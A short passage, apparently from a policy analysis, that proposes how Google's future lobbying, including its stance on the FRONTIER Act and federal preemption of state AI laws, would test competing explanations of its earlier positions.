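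Google's lobbying under the Democratic majorities elected in November 2026 will provide another test of these explanations. If climate change returns to Google's list of AI's benefits, that will support the adaptation explanation. Google's position on the FRONTIER Act will be a more important test. Support for the November version, which leaves stricter state laws in force, would be somewhat hard to explain by commercial interest. If Google instead kept asking Congress to override state laws, but in gentler language, both explanations would have predicted it.
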